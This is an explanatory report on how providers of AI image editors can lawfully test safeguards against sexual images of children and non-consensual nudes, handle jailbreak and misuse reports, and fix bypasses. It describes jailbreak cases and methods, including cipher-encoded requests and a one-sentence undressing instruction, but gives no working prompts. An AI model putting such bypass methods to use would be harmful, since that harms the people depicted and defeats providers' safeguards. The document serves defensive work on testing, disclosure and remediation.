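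A 2026 court decision on AI-generated images probably does not protect companies that test their models. The Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026) summarises the appeal, which concerned hyper-realistic images that a man had made with an AI image generator. On 25 August the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the charge of possessing them. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* explains that the decision concerns possession at home of AI-generated material that depicts no particular child. The dismissal did not extend to the charges of producing and distributing the images, according to law.co. A company's test begins with producing material, and it takes place in an office or a data centre.

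Not all federal courts treat possession this way. The Department of Justice's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* reports a case in which the judge rejected a similar constitutional challenge and a jury convicted the defendant of receiving and possessing AI-generated abuse images. Providers should therefore not rely on the Anderegg decision when planning tests.

US senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim have proposed a bill to remove CSAM from AI training data, with legal protection for companies that comply in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* says that NIST would write a voluntary framework for screening datasets, and that companies that followed it would gain protection from civil liability. The bill would help companies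 search their training data, but it would not protect a company that generated CSAM to test a filter, and its protection from civil claims would not cover criminal prosecution.

On 3 August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one of the selected bills it covers as enacted. That was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns the publication and removal of intimate images. No federal defence for testers appears to have become law since then.

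Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University whom Mithani interviewed, recommends a narrow law that would let technology companies red-team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. The Department of Justice could act faster by publishing a letter promising not to prosecute such work, but a later administration could withdraw it. Private agreements with individual companies are also possible, although Pfefferkorn doubts they would work on a large scale.

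If the law gave testers immunity, offenders might call themselves testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, but anyone can set up a company, so the law would also have to specify which companies qualify. The UK's advance checks deal with this problem better. Pfefferkorn has also met the political objection that making testing legally safer would help big technology companies when they deserve punishment. A well-drafted law could address this by protecting testing without excusing companies that release products that failed the tests.

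### Substitutes that avoid making the material

#### Testing the abilities separately

A tester can check whether a model generates ordinary pictures of children and, separately, nude adults. The charity Thorn suggests that a model capable of both can also produce sexual images of children, because image models combine things they have learned separately. This test is lawful in most places and takes an afternoon, but it is crude. Many general image models can do both to some extent, so the result rarely distinguishes a well-protected product from a poorly protected one. It also does not show whether the filters would stop the combination.

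A model that fails at one of the two is probably safer, but the tester may just have chosen poor prompts. Removing training data doesn't prove that a model can't produce the material either. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani about preliminary experiments in which researchers filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children. The model could still draw a child wearing glasses. This result covers only one harmless combination, and the model may have learned enough from the remaining 6%, but a provider can seldom be sure that it has removed more than that 94%.

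#### Checking the filter with the generator disconnected

An input filter checks written requests before the model generates an image, so the provider can disconnect the image model, send the filter prohibited requests and count how many it blocks. Lawyers should approve the wording first, since the requests may raise legal problems in some countries.

If the filter blocks 196 of 200 requests, the four it misses might still have failed, because the model might have refused them or the output filter might have caught the pictures. The 2% miss rate is therefore an upper limit on the attack success rate for those requests, and allowing for chance raises that limit to about 5%. For a hosted service, this test is the most useful of the substitutes. It works only if it uses the same filter and settings as the live product, and it cannot reveal a route that skips the filter.

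The output filter is harder to test because testing it requires a picture. A provider can check whether it detects nudity in pictures of consenting adults and whether it recognises children in ordinary clothed photographs. Poor performance on either check reveals a fault. A filter that does well on both will probably recognise the combination, but nobody has shown that it does.

#### Comparing training data with known files

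Hash-matching checks a dataset for known abuse images. Software turns each file into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of abuse images that investigators have already identified. Some kinds of hash still match after small changes to the image, such as resizing. Nobody has to look at the pictures, and a match gives the provider strong grounds for removing the file and finding out where it came from.

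A scan that finds no matches shows only that the dataset contains no listed files that the software could recognise. The border scans described by the UK government have the same weakness. They check files against a police database of millions of unique files, but cannot detect newly made material that nobody has added to it. Even if a dataset contained no illegal material, the model might still be able to combine harmless things into a prohibited picture.

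#### Working with an authorised organisation

Some organisations are legally allowed to hold CSAM. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only group with federal authorisation to handle it, according to Mithani. A provider can send its output filter to such an organisation, which runs the filter on real material and returns the counts. This gives the best available measure of the filter's recall.

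The images may not resemble what the provider's own model would generate, though. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025. A collection like that can show whether a filter recognises synthetic abuse images, but not whether users can bypass a particular photo editor's safeguards.

Diagnosing the filter's failures is also slow. If the partner reports that the filter missed 50 of 1,000 images, the provider's engineers cannot look at the 50 to find out why. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that relying on authorised partners slows Thorn's work for this reason. Partners can help by describing the missed images, such as by noting that most were dark or showed several people.

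#### Combining the results

A provider might estimate the combined miss rate by multiplying the results for each filter. If the input filter misses 2% of requests and the output filter misses 5% of known images, about 0.1% would get past both. This assumes that the two filters' misses are unrelated. The true figure could be higher if the filters share blind spots, as OpenAI's two checks on Images 2.0 did to some extent, or lower if the model refuses some of the requests. The calculation is worth doing, but presenting 0.1% as a measured success rate would be misleading because the provider didn't test the whole system.

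### Consent and evidence in tests with adults

Testers have much more freedom with intimate images of adults, because the subjects can consent. The written agreement should cover which edits are permitted, who will see the results, how long the company will keep them, whether an outside reviewer or an authority may examine them, and whether engineers may use them to train a filter. Under EU data protection law, people can withdraw their consent later. The company then has to stop using their photographs, but the earlier tests remain lawful.

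Computer-generated subjects avoid most of these difficulties, because the ban on intimate images covers only identifiable people. A generated face may still resemble a real person, so the team should run an image search and discard close matches. The subject must also look unmistakably adult, because the ban on CSAM covers wholly synthetic children, and a face that could pass for 16 may make the test illegal. Choosing faces that look well over 30 is a simple way to reduce this risk.

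Afterwards, the provider needs evidence for an authority but should not hold a growing archive of nude pictures. A reasonable procedure is to have a second person confirm each judgement, then record the file's hash and a short written description, and delete the picture on a fixed date. The prompts, versions and decisions stay in the log. The team can later use the hash to prove that a surviving copy is the same file, but not to recreate the picture. Nobody can reconsider a borderline judgement once the picture is deleted, so it makes sense to keep borderline pictures a little longer if the subject has agreed.

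If a picture seems to show a child, staff should not copy it or email it to a colleague as evidence, because each copy may be another offence. Deleting it immediately can also be a mistake. In the United States, the REPORT Act of 2024 requires companies to preserve for a year the reports of CSAM they make to NCMEC. The lawyer named in the test plan should therefore decide, with the police or a hotline where necessary, what the company must report, keep and destroy.

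### Outside researchers and safe harbour

Much of the public evidence about image safeguards comes from outsiders, such as Yang and colleagues and the non-profit AI Forensics. Even when outsiders avoid illegal material, their tests may break a provider's terms of service. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has complained that AI companies forbid outsiders to test whether products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can be jailbroken in ways that threaten US national security. Companies do allow some testing through bounty programmes, but they set the rules and may choose who takes part. A researcher who breaks the terms of service can lose an account during a study and could be sued for breach of contract.

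Computer-misuse laws, which punish unauthorised access to computers, are a less likely but more serious threat to testers. Typing a strange request into one's own account is very different from breaking into a server, but opening new accounts after a ban or writing a script to get round a usage limit looks more like unauthorised access. Realistic tests often need both of these workarounds.

Mithani recounts that fear of prosecution used to discourage security researchers in the United States from reporting flaws. In 2022 the Department of Justice adopted a policy of not charging "good-faith security research" under the main federal computer-misuse law. The policy may give AI testers only limited protection, because it is unclear whether getting a photo editor to produce a nude counts as security research. It also does not stop a company from suing or protect anyone from charges over CSAM.

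According to an open letter quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, traditional security research has company safe harbours and official protection, while AI safety research has few such protections. A provider could partly fix this now by adopting the kind of safe harbour that NIST recommends, but it cannot waive criminal law or consent on behalf of a person in a photograph. A safe harbour for image tools should therefore apply only to tests with consenting or computer-generated adults.

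Providers can reasonably object that a researcher trying forty versions of an edit looks just like an abuser in the logs, and that abusers who are caught will claim to be researchers. Registering researchers would help, but a provider that knows which accounts are theirs could treat them differently, and their tests would then no longer show what ordinary users experience. An independent body could hold the list and confirm a researcher's identity only after the provider suspends the account. This would cost money and delay some suspensions, though probably not by much.

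Providers may also fear that a researcher will publish a working bypass before they can fix it. An agreed delay in publication addresses most of this concern, but it needs an end date so that a provider cannot suppress an embarrassing result indefinitely. A less respectable objection is that every finding puts the provider on notice of misuse that it is expected to correct under the EU rule. Without the researcher, the provider may receive that notice from a victim instead.

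Pfefferkorn's proposal would protect only employees and contractors, not independent researchers. That restriction is sensible for CSAM, because as few people as possible should make or view it. But it would be a mistake to apply it to tests with consenting adults, which expose nobody to comparable harm and are more credible when the provider doesn't choose the tester.

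## Receiving, recording and sorting misuse reports

Under the EU rule, a provider has to correct misuse that it observes or hears about. Reports often arrive as an angry email, a click on a feedback button or a call from a journalist. Before an engineer can fix anything, staff have to acknowledge the report, record it, check whether they already know about the problem, try to reproduce it, decide how urgent it is and assign it to someone who can act.

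Software companies have handled reports of flaws for decades, and the international standards body ISO has two standards on the subject. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) covers contact between a company and the people who report flaws. ISO confirmed it in 2024 and has since marked it for revision. ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO, 2019) covers the work inside the company. Under that standard, a company should document how it tracks every reported flaw, name who is responsible at each stage, give someone the authority to decide, and set a target schedule for developing repairs. A photo-editing company could adopt all of these practices unchanged. The software industry's approach fits less well when staff try to reproduce a reported problem or judge its severity.

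### Where reports come from

The easiest channel is a button inside the product, which can automatically attach the request, the image and the version in use, so the report arrives nearly complete. But only users see the button, and a user who has just made a fake nude from a colleague's photo has little reason to report it. These reports come mostly from users surprised by a result, and almost never from the person in the image.

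Victims know what harm a generated picture has done and where it has spread, but usually not what the user typed or even which tool made it. Researchers can supply the exact requests and how many times they worked, though often for pictures that have hurt nobody. A bounty brings in more researchers, but only for the problems it pays for.

Child-protection hotlines see material from many sources, so they may notice that offenders have started recommending a particular product, but they often can't send the provider the images they receive. Police may ask the company to preserve data and say little about why. A journalist's call usually means a method is already circulating and an article will soon make it better known.

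Only the provider's own monitoring, of these channels, doesn't depend on somebody complaining. It also captures failed attempts, which nobody reports. However, the software finds only the patterns someone has set it to detect.

All these reports should go into one case system, even if victims and researchers use different forms. According to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit*, a dedicated email address or web form gets the information to people who can fix the problem. The company shouldn't restrict who may use this address or form. The European edition of ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2020) sets no special requirements for reporters, who can be amateurs or ordinary users and needn't have found the flaw themselves.

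People also have to know that the reporting channel exists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers were unaware of the reporting options, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and only one gave guidance on CSAM.

### How much depends on victims

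In a brief for the organisation Agora Digital, Shultz and colleagues found 50 members of the European Parliament depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Forty-six were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. "Associated with" is a broad category. Only eight members had manipulated images live on the sites, and most of the others appeared on pages that linked to AI tools, or in search results whose content was gone or may never have existed.

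The brief's legal argument doesn't depend on the exact count. Under EU data protection law, enforcement largely relies on victims noticing the material and complaining. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires small sites only to respond to notices. Victims can have material erased for only one web address and one person at a time, if at all. Nearly four months after authorities seized a site called CFAKE, search results for ten members still led to it. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to act on their own initiative, so that victims no longer have to search for the material themselves.

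The audit covered websites that publish or link to such material, not how AI providers treat people who write to them. Victims probably face a worse version of the same problem with providers, because a fake picture rarely shows which product made it. The EU ban requires providers to correct misuse they observe themselves, which should help, but someone whose picture circulates in a private chat will still usually have to find it first. To avoid adding to victims' work, a provider should accept "I don't know" as an answer to every technical question on its form, and its staff should search the logs themselves.

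### Which companies accept jailbreak reports

In late 2026, a researcher with a working jailbreak often has no obvious place to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for doing so. Both work in AI safety and have reported jailbreaks themselves, so they have a stake in the issue, but the companies' own pages mostly support their claim.

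In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems that excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. A reliable way to generate fake nude images of strangers might qualify, although it would harm someone other than the user. The bounty does cover ways of evading an account ban. OpenAI also has a separate form on which anyone can report content that breaks its policies. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned an earlier bounty for biological risks into an ongoing private programme that pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak.

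Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also covers only biological threats, and pays up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks. Participants in either company's programme must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a researcher outside these programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak concerning weapons of mass destruction. That seems too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a public form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. Anyone can also report cyberattack jailbreaks of the company's model Fable 5 through an unpaid programme, without signing an agreement.

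Google's bounty for AI flaws excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* explains that Google asks people to report them through the feedback buttons in its products instead. Google's reason is that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. That may justify not paying for each report, but it is a poor reason to give people a worse reporting form. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they got no acknowledgement and found nowhere to describe a method rather than a single response. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, and an email to SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak got only an automated reply.

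The money and the best-organised channels are for reports about biological weapons and cyberattacks. None of these programmes specialises in intimate images, so someone who finds a reliable way to make a model undress people in photographs has to report it through a general content form or hope for an exception.

Permanent non-disclosure agreements also hide how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take. Anthropic's forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that agreements should keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay. This would suit image tools well, since the public needs to know that a bypass existed but doesn't need the wording of the prompt.

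### What the record should hold

People who report flaws want short forms, but the organisations that receive the reports want detail. Longpre and colleagues compared systems with as few as seven fields, on OpenAI's security bounty form, and as many as 53. Their own tool, FLARE-AI, creates a report that the user can download or send to several organisations. The tool has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and shows only those relevant to the case. It accepts every kind of flaw, an approach that draws on the group's earlier paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025).

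A provider can make its form shorter still, because it can take much of the record from its own logs. The reporter needs to supply only what the company can't find out for itself. A usable record for a photo editor holds what a red team would log, plus details of the reporter, the people affected and the spread:

| Field | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Case | A unique number, and links to earlier cases with the same picture, method or account |
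| Reporter | How the report arrived, how to reply, and whether the person wants to stay anonymous |
| System | The product, the versions of the model and filters, and whether the user came through the app, the website, the programming interface or another company's product |
| Time and place | When it happened, with the time zone, and in which country |
| Input | The exact text, the uploaded files and the order of the steps |
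| Settings | Account type, language and any options the user changed |
| Tries | All attempts, including refusals, and how many succeeded |
| Output | The picture, if the company may lawfully keep it and needs it. Otherwise a hash and a short description. For suspected CSAM, only the reference number from the hotline or police, unless the lawyer says otherwise |
| People affected | Whether anyone is identifiable, whether they are adults, whether they consented and whether they know |
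| Spread | Where the picture or the method has appeared, and whether the reporter plans to publish |
| Decisions | Who decided what, when and why |

Existing forms often leave out important details. Most of the reporting systems in the survey recorded little more than the model's name, although developers said they also needed the version, how the user accessed it and the location. Only two asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, information that recipients considered critical for setting priorities.

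The form should ask about CSAM at the start, before the reporter can attach anything. Child-safety experts told Longpre and colleagues that people may file such a case under "harms to children" or "human rights" rather than a sexual category, so choosing either should bring up a CSAM warning. Some experts also wanted to limit free text, because a detailed description could itself be illegal to distribute.

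### Acknowledging and matching reports

An automatic reply should go out at once to confirm that the report arrived and give the reporter a case number to quote later. A person should then write back, ideally within a working day, to say who is handling the case and when to expect an update. Victims need this reply sooner than researchers do, and in plainer language.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute also recommend unique case numbers and tools that make reports easy to copy and share, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work, and advise companies to deal with known weaknesses before inviting the public to find more. Otherwise, most of the first month's reports will describe weaknesses the company already knew about.

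Duplicate reports are harder to spot for generative AI than for ordinary software. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports that differ slightly in prompt or output could flood a system, and suggested comparing their meaning rather than their exact text. A photo editor can also compare hashes to find copies of the same picture and search for other reports about the same account.

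A company that merges duplicate reports should still keep a record of each person affected. If forty women report pictures that users made with the same prompt, the engineers have only one fault to repair, but the company still needs to help each woman. The number of duplicates is also useful, because a sudden rise suggests that the method is spreading.

### Reproducing a result that depends on chance

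Anyone with the right version and steps can usually reproduce a software flaw, but an image generator may refuse a request 39 times and produce a nude on the fortieth attempt. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that flaws in machine-learning systems are often harder to identify precisely than those in software but can still be easy to exploit.

Suppose a user reports one success in 40 tries, and the true success rate is 2.5%. An engineer who repeats the request 40 times has a 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%, chance of seeing at least one success. The company would wrongly close more than a third of such reports as impossible to reproduce. A 95% chance of seeing the fault takes about 120 tries, three times as many as the user made. If the user succeeded on the first try, tripling gives only three tries, which is too few because that success may have been luck. A minimum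 of 30 tries would give the engineer about a 96% chance of reproducing a method that works 10% of the time.

Some companies set a threshold for how often a reported method must work. OpenAI's public safety bounty accepts attacks that hijack someone else's AI agent only if they work at least half the time. A similar threshold would be a mistake for a photo editor, because a user whose first attempt fails can try again.

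The product may have changed since the report, so engineers should run the test on the old version if they still have it, then on the current one. If they can't reproduce the problem, they can record that, but it doesn't mean the report was false. The legal limits on red teaming apply to these tests too.

### Deciding what comes first

Anthropic has published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic argues that a shared scale would help developers sort new findings as they arrive. It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. Staff may raise the resulting level if it understates the danger, but may not lower it.

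Part of Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks works for intimate images, but the score for going beyond existing tools does not. A jailbreak that scores zero on that measure is classed as only informational, regardless of its other features. Nudifying apps already exist, so a new way to undress people with a mainstream photo editor could score zero. But a woman whose colleague uses it on her picture is harmed just as much, even if the colleague could have used another app.

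A photo editor's provider can instead judge reports by five criteria. Severity is how badly the material could hurt someone. Sexual images of children rank highest, followed closely by explicit pictures of identifiable adults. Repeatability is how often the method works. Ease is how little skill and time it takes, which the copying check in the test plan measures. Reach is how many photographs, accounts and products it works on. Current exploitation is whether people are already using it.

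It is safer to let severity set a report's minimum urgency, and use the other criteria to raise it, than to add up all five scores. If the scores were added, a bypass that is easy, reliable and popular but fairly harmless could outrank a single report of child abuse. Unknown answers shouldn't count as low scores, because victims can seldom say how a picture was made and their reports would otherwise end up at the bottom of the list.

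Severity can also differ for an individual and for society. Researchers made this point to Longpre and colleagues, whose form has a separate rating for each. A prompt that puts women in bikinis may do less harm per use than one that produces nudes, but a hundred thousand uses are still a serious problem.

### Helping the person and repairing the system

Unlike a software report, which is mainly about a product, a misuse report may also be about a person who needs help today. One report can therefore need two tracks, one for the product and one for the person, with different staff and different measures of success.

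On the victim's track, a trained member of staff finds out what she wants, removes any copy the company hosts, preserves the evidence and explains how to contact other platforms, a hotline or the police. She shouldn't have to wait for engineers to reproduce the problem. On the system track, engineers work out which safeguard failed and how to correct it. They usually don't need her name, and often don't need the picture. Each track must stay open until its own work is finished, because a new filter won't remove a picture already in circulation, and deleting that picture won't prevent someone from making another.

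The child-safety organisations that advised Longpre and colleagues recommended a similar split for CSAM, with detailed evidence going to a body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation and a version without sensitive material going into the flaw-reporting system. FLARE-AI is stricter and blocks CSAM reports, directing people to the authorities instead. That makes sense for a tool that can send one report to dozens of organisations. But a provider should accept the version without sensitive material, because otherwise it might never learn that its product had failed.

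### Four invented reports

Suppose the photo-editing company from the test plan receives four reports on the same morning.

- Report A comes from a woman who says that a nude made from her holiday photograph is circulating among her colleagues. It carries the company's watermark. She doesn't know who made it.
- Report B comes from a researcher who found a one-sentence instruction that undressed 18 of 20 computer-generated adults on a free account. The researcher plans to publish in 60 days.
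- Report C comes from a child-protection hotline. Members of a closed forum are recommending the editor's marking tool for making sexual images of children. The hotline sends no pictures.
- Report D consists of 60 flags within an hour, mostly from new accounts, accusing one customer of making nudes. The pictures show an adult model in swimsuits.

| | Severity | Repeatability | Ease | Reach | In use now? | Urgency |
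| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | High | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Immediate for the victim, same day for the system |
| B | High | About 90% | One sentence | Most photographs tried | No sign yet | Same day |
| C | Highest | Unknown | Apparently easy | Unknown | Apparently yes | Immediate |
| D | Low | Nothing to repeat | Not relevant | One account | No | Within a few days |

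The company handles Report C first. It probably can't test the claim lawfully, so waiting for proof would mean waiting indefinitely. The head of safety restricts the marking tool while the lawyer deals with the hotline and decides what the company must preserve. This will annoy customers who use the tool to remove lampposts, but they can manage without it for a few days.

A different person calls the woman in report A at the same time, so her case doesn't have to wait for report C. Staff then search the logs for her picture and find that the account behind it used almost the same instruction as the researcher in report B. The two cases now share a system track. Report B was already urgent, and the company now knows that people are using the method. With only 20 tries, the true success rate could be from about 70% to 99%, but the priority would be the same at either end of that range.

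Report D looks like an attempt to get a rival suspended. Someone should still look at the pictures and ask the customer about the model's consent, without suspending the account in the meantime.

The company then assigns each track to one named person and sets one date for it. The engineers who run the company's own filters take the joint case from A and B. Because the company rents its image model, it also sends the method, without the woman's details, to the model's supplier.

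### When a bypass works on several companies' products

A flaw in one company's software is usually that company's to repair, unless the flaw is in a shared component. But a prompt that bypasses one product's safeguards may also work on products that share no code with it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, so a researcher who wants every affected company to know has to fill in a separate form for each. The agreements that bounty participants sign may not allow them to report to other companies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this legally unclear.

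Several groups have proposed a central clearing point for reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes coordination centres whose subscribers would receive the reports that concern them. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to everything tagged with one of its Llama models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body that also grades reports, tells all affected companies at once and publishes how long repairs take. They base this on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated software repairs across companies since 1988.

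FLARE-AI already provides some of the routing, but nobody has measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason their tool doesn't store reports by default. Sending a bypass to twenty companies also means that any of them could leak it. That risk seems worth taking when a method clearly works on several products, because an attacker who has it can try it on all of them in an afternoon.

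Companies also have to pass reports along the supply chain. Mistral AI said in *Safety by Design*, an annual progress report from Thorn (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), that it relied on Black Forest Labs for image generation. A user who complained to Mistral about an image might therefore have found a fault in either company's safeguards. The company that receives such a complaint should pass on the technical details and stay in touch with the person who complained.

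### False and exaggerated reports

Some reports are honest mistakes. Anthropic wrote that some of the potential Fable 5 jailbreaks people had disclosed to it were entirely benign responses. This is plausible, since people often assume that any answer on an alarming subject is a safeguard failure. But a company that grades its own safeguards has a reason to find reports harmless. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a company may also fear creating a record that later helps someone sue it. A sensible check is to have a second person from outside the product team review a random sample of rejected reports.

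Other reports are malicious. Someone may flag an artist's lawful work to get the artist's account suspended, or pose as a victim to find out who made a picture. Staff should never tell a reporter the name of an account holder, however sympathetic the story. The police can request it through the proper legal process. But demanding identity documents before doing anything would drive away many real victims, so the company should require very little proof to hide a picture temporarily and much more to close someone's account.

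### Logs and privacy

Most of this depends on logs, and a photo editor's logs are unusually sensitive because they contain pictures of people who have never used the product and don't know that it holds their photograph. EU data protection law requires a company to have a lawful reason for keeping personal data, to keep no more than it needs and to delete it when the reason ends. The law doesn't set one retention period for all logs, but a company can't keep old pictures just because they might prove useful.

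Short retention periods also hurt victims. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, a policy it says has real costs with customers. For a photo-editing tool, 30 days may be too short. If a woman discovers a picture of herself three months after a colleague made it, the company could no longer trace the request.

One compromise is to delete the pictures early but keep a hash of each output for longer, with the account number and the time. If a victim comes forward later, the company can compare her copy with the list, and software on her own phone could compute the hash so that she needn't send the picture. Cropping or heavy editing can prevent a match. The list remains personal data because it leads to an account, but it is much less dangerous to hold than an archive of nudes. Once a report arrives, the company can freeze the relevant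 records, limit who may open them and set a date to review whether it still needs them.

### Telling the authorities

Companies must pass some reports to outside bodies. US law requires online providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know of it, even if no user has reported it. According to Portnoff and Simpson, Google said that it had found CSAM while preparing training data in 2025 and reported it to NCMEC, although Thorn did not audit the companies' accounts. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to alert the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A photo editor with a public gallery probably counts as a hosting service, but it is less clear whether one that only returns a file does.

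The AI Act has its own duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, which usually don't include ordinary photo editors. Reporting through FLARE-AI doesn't fulfil any of these duties, because its makers designed it to coordinate repairs, not to file reports with regulators.

When a report concerns an intimate picture of an adult, the law often lets the provider choose whether to contact the police. The provider should then normally follow the victim's wishes, since an investigation may make more people aware of the picture. The provider can preserve the evidence so that she doesn't have to decide on the day she finds out.

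## Correcting a bypass and checking the correction

Once a provider confirms a report, it has to choose a correction. The fastest corrections usually block too little or too much, while precise ones take longer and need testing. Providers therefore often respond to a serious case with a rough correction on the first day and a better one later.

### Choosing a corrective measure

The table compares the main options for a hosted image editor. The times are rough estimates for a provider that has already built the necessary controls.

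| Measure | Time needed | What it stops | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend an account | Minutes | One customer, until they open another account | Few, unless the customer did nothing wrong |
| Block a pattern | Hours | A particular wording or file, and close copies | Few if the pattern is narrow |
| Update a classifier | A day to several weeks | Often a whole family of methods | May refuse more legitimate requests |
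| Retrain the model's refusals | Weeks or more | Requests that get past the filters | May change the model's behaviour elsewhere |
| Restrict a feature | Minutes to hours | Everything that depends on the feature | Every legitimate user loses it too |
| Withdraw the system | Minutes to hours | Everything | Everyone loses the product |

In the invented reports from the previous section, a man used a one-sentence instruction to undress a colleague in a photograph, and a researcher reported almost the same instruction. Suspending the man's account is justified, but anyone else who knows the sentence can still use it. Blocking the sentence stops people who paste it unchanged from a forum, but they can get around the block by changing a word. The block also doesn't affect the editor's marking tool.

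A classifier is a smaller AI model that sorts requests or pictures into allowed and blocked. It learns from examples, so it can recognise a wording nobody has sent before. Retraining the image model protects even when the filters miss a request, but the company in the example rents its model and would have to persuade the supplier to do it. Returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is much faster, but it helps only if the earlier version resists the bypass.

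Restricting a feature is easy if engineers have built a switch for it. A company that never built one for its marking tool may discover in an emergency that it can only turn off the whole editor.

The response should be proportionate to the harm. The think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that the US government assess the severity of each new jailbreak and match its response to it. Anthropic's draft severity scale also lets staff raise a jailbreak's rating when a fix is unlikely soon. The same adjustment makes sense for image tools, because a bypass that stays open for three months can hurt many more people than one that engineers fix within a day.

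### Containing the problem before repairing it

In June 2026, a reported bypass led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its newly released model, Fable 5. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards against cyberattacks. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

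The withdrawal lasted 19 days, and Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its tests, many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Blocking only the technique would have been a less drastic way to contain it, but the government's order left the company little choice. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report, and Anthropic gives no figure for variants, which an attacker would try next.

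Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed a broad restriction. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, which let people use it for other subjects while researchers worked on a more precise filter. The researchers rewrote the filter's rules to describe in detail which harmless uses to allow, asked experts to comment, and retrained the filter. In August, this cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but it published no bypass rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened the protection.

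Fable 5 sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A photo editor could similarly pass doubtful requests to a tool that can only adjust colour and brightness. A customer with a swimwear catalogue would then get part of what they wanted.

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Action on reports of CSAM, like the hotline's in the previous section, shouldn't wait for confirmation.

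Temporary restrictions can easily become permanent, because nobody gets into trouble for leaving one in place. Giving each restriction an owner and a review date helps prevent this. The owner should lift the restriction only after the lasting fix has passed its own test.

### Learning a family of bypasses from a few examples

A report usually contains one or two working examples, but the repair has to cover thousands of requests that nobody has sent yet. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (November 2024) tested whether that was possible for chatbots. They used six known jailbreaking strategies against three language models, each with a filter that read the user's request first. They gave each defence a few successful examples of a strategy, then tested it on new attacks.

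Some of the new attacks used the same strategy for different harmful requests. Others used a variant that was new to the defence. For example, the defence might learn from a request written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and then be tested on one in Morse code.

The researchers compared five defences. One generated text patterns to block, another trained the filter further, and the other three changed the prompts or used simpler classifiers. All five could use extra examples written by a language model, which produced up to 1,000 imitations of the observed jailbreaks for each jailbreak strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers called this proliferation.

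The retrained filter did best. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for the unseen variants. Text patterns also worked well on attacks of the same kind, cutting their success more than fifteenfold, but they did noticeably worse on the variants. Without the imitations, the retrained filter let through 12% of attacks across both groups, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Refusals of ordinary chat requests rose only slightly.

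The models tested are now old, and the defences faced easier conditions than they would in practice. The researchers prepared the attacks in advance, so no attacker could adapt to the repaired filter. They also assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is harder when it depends on whether the person shown in a nude image consented.

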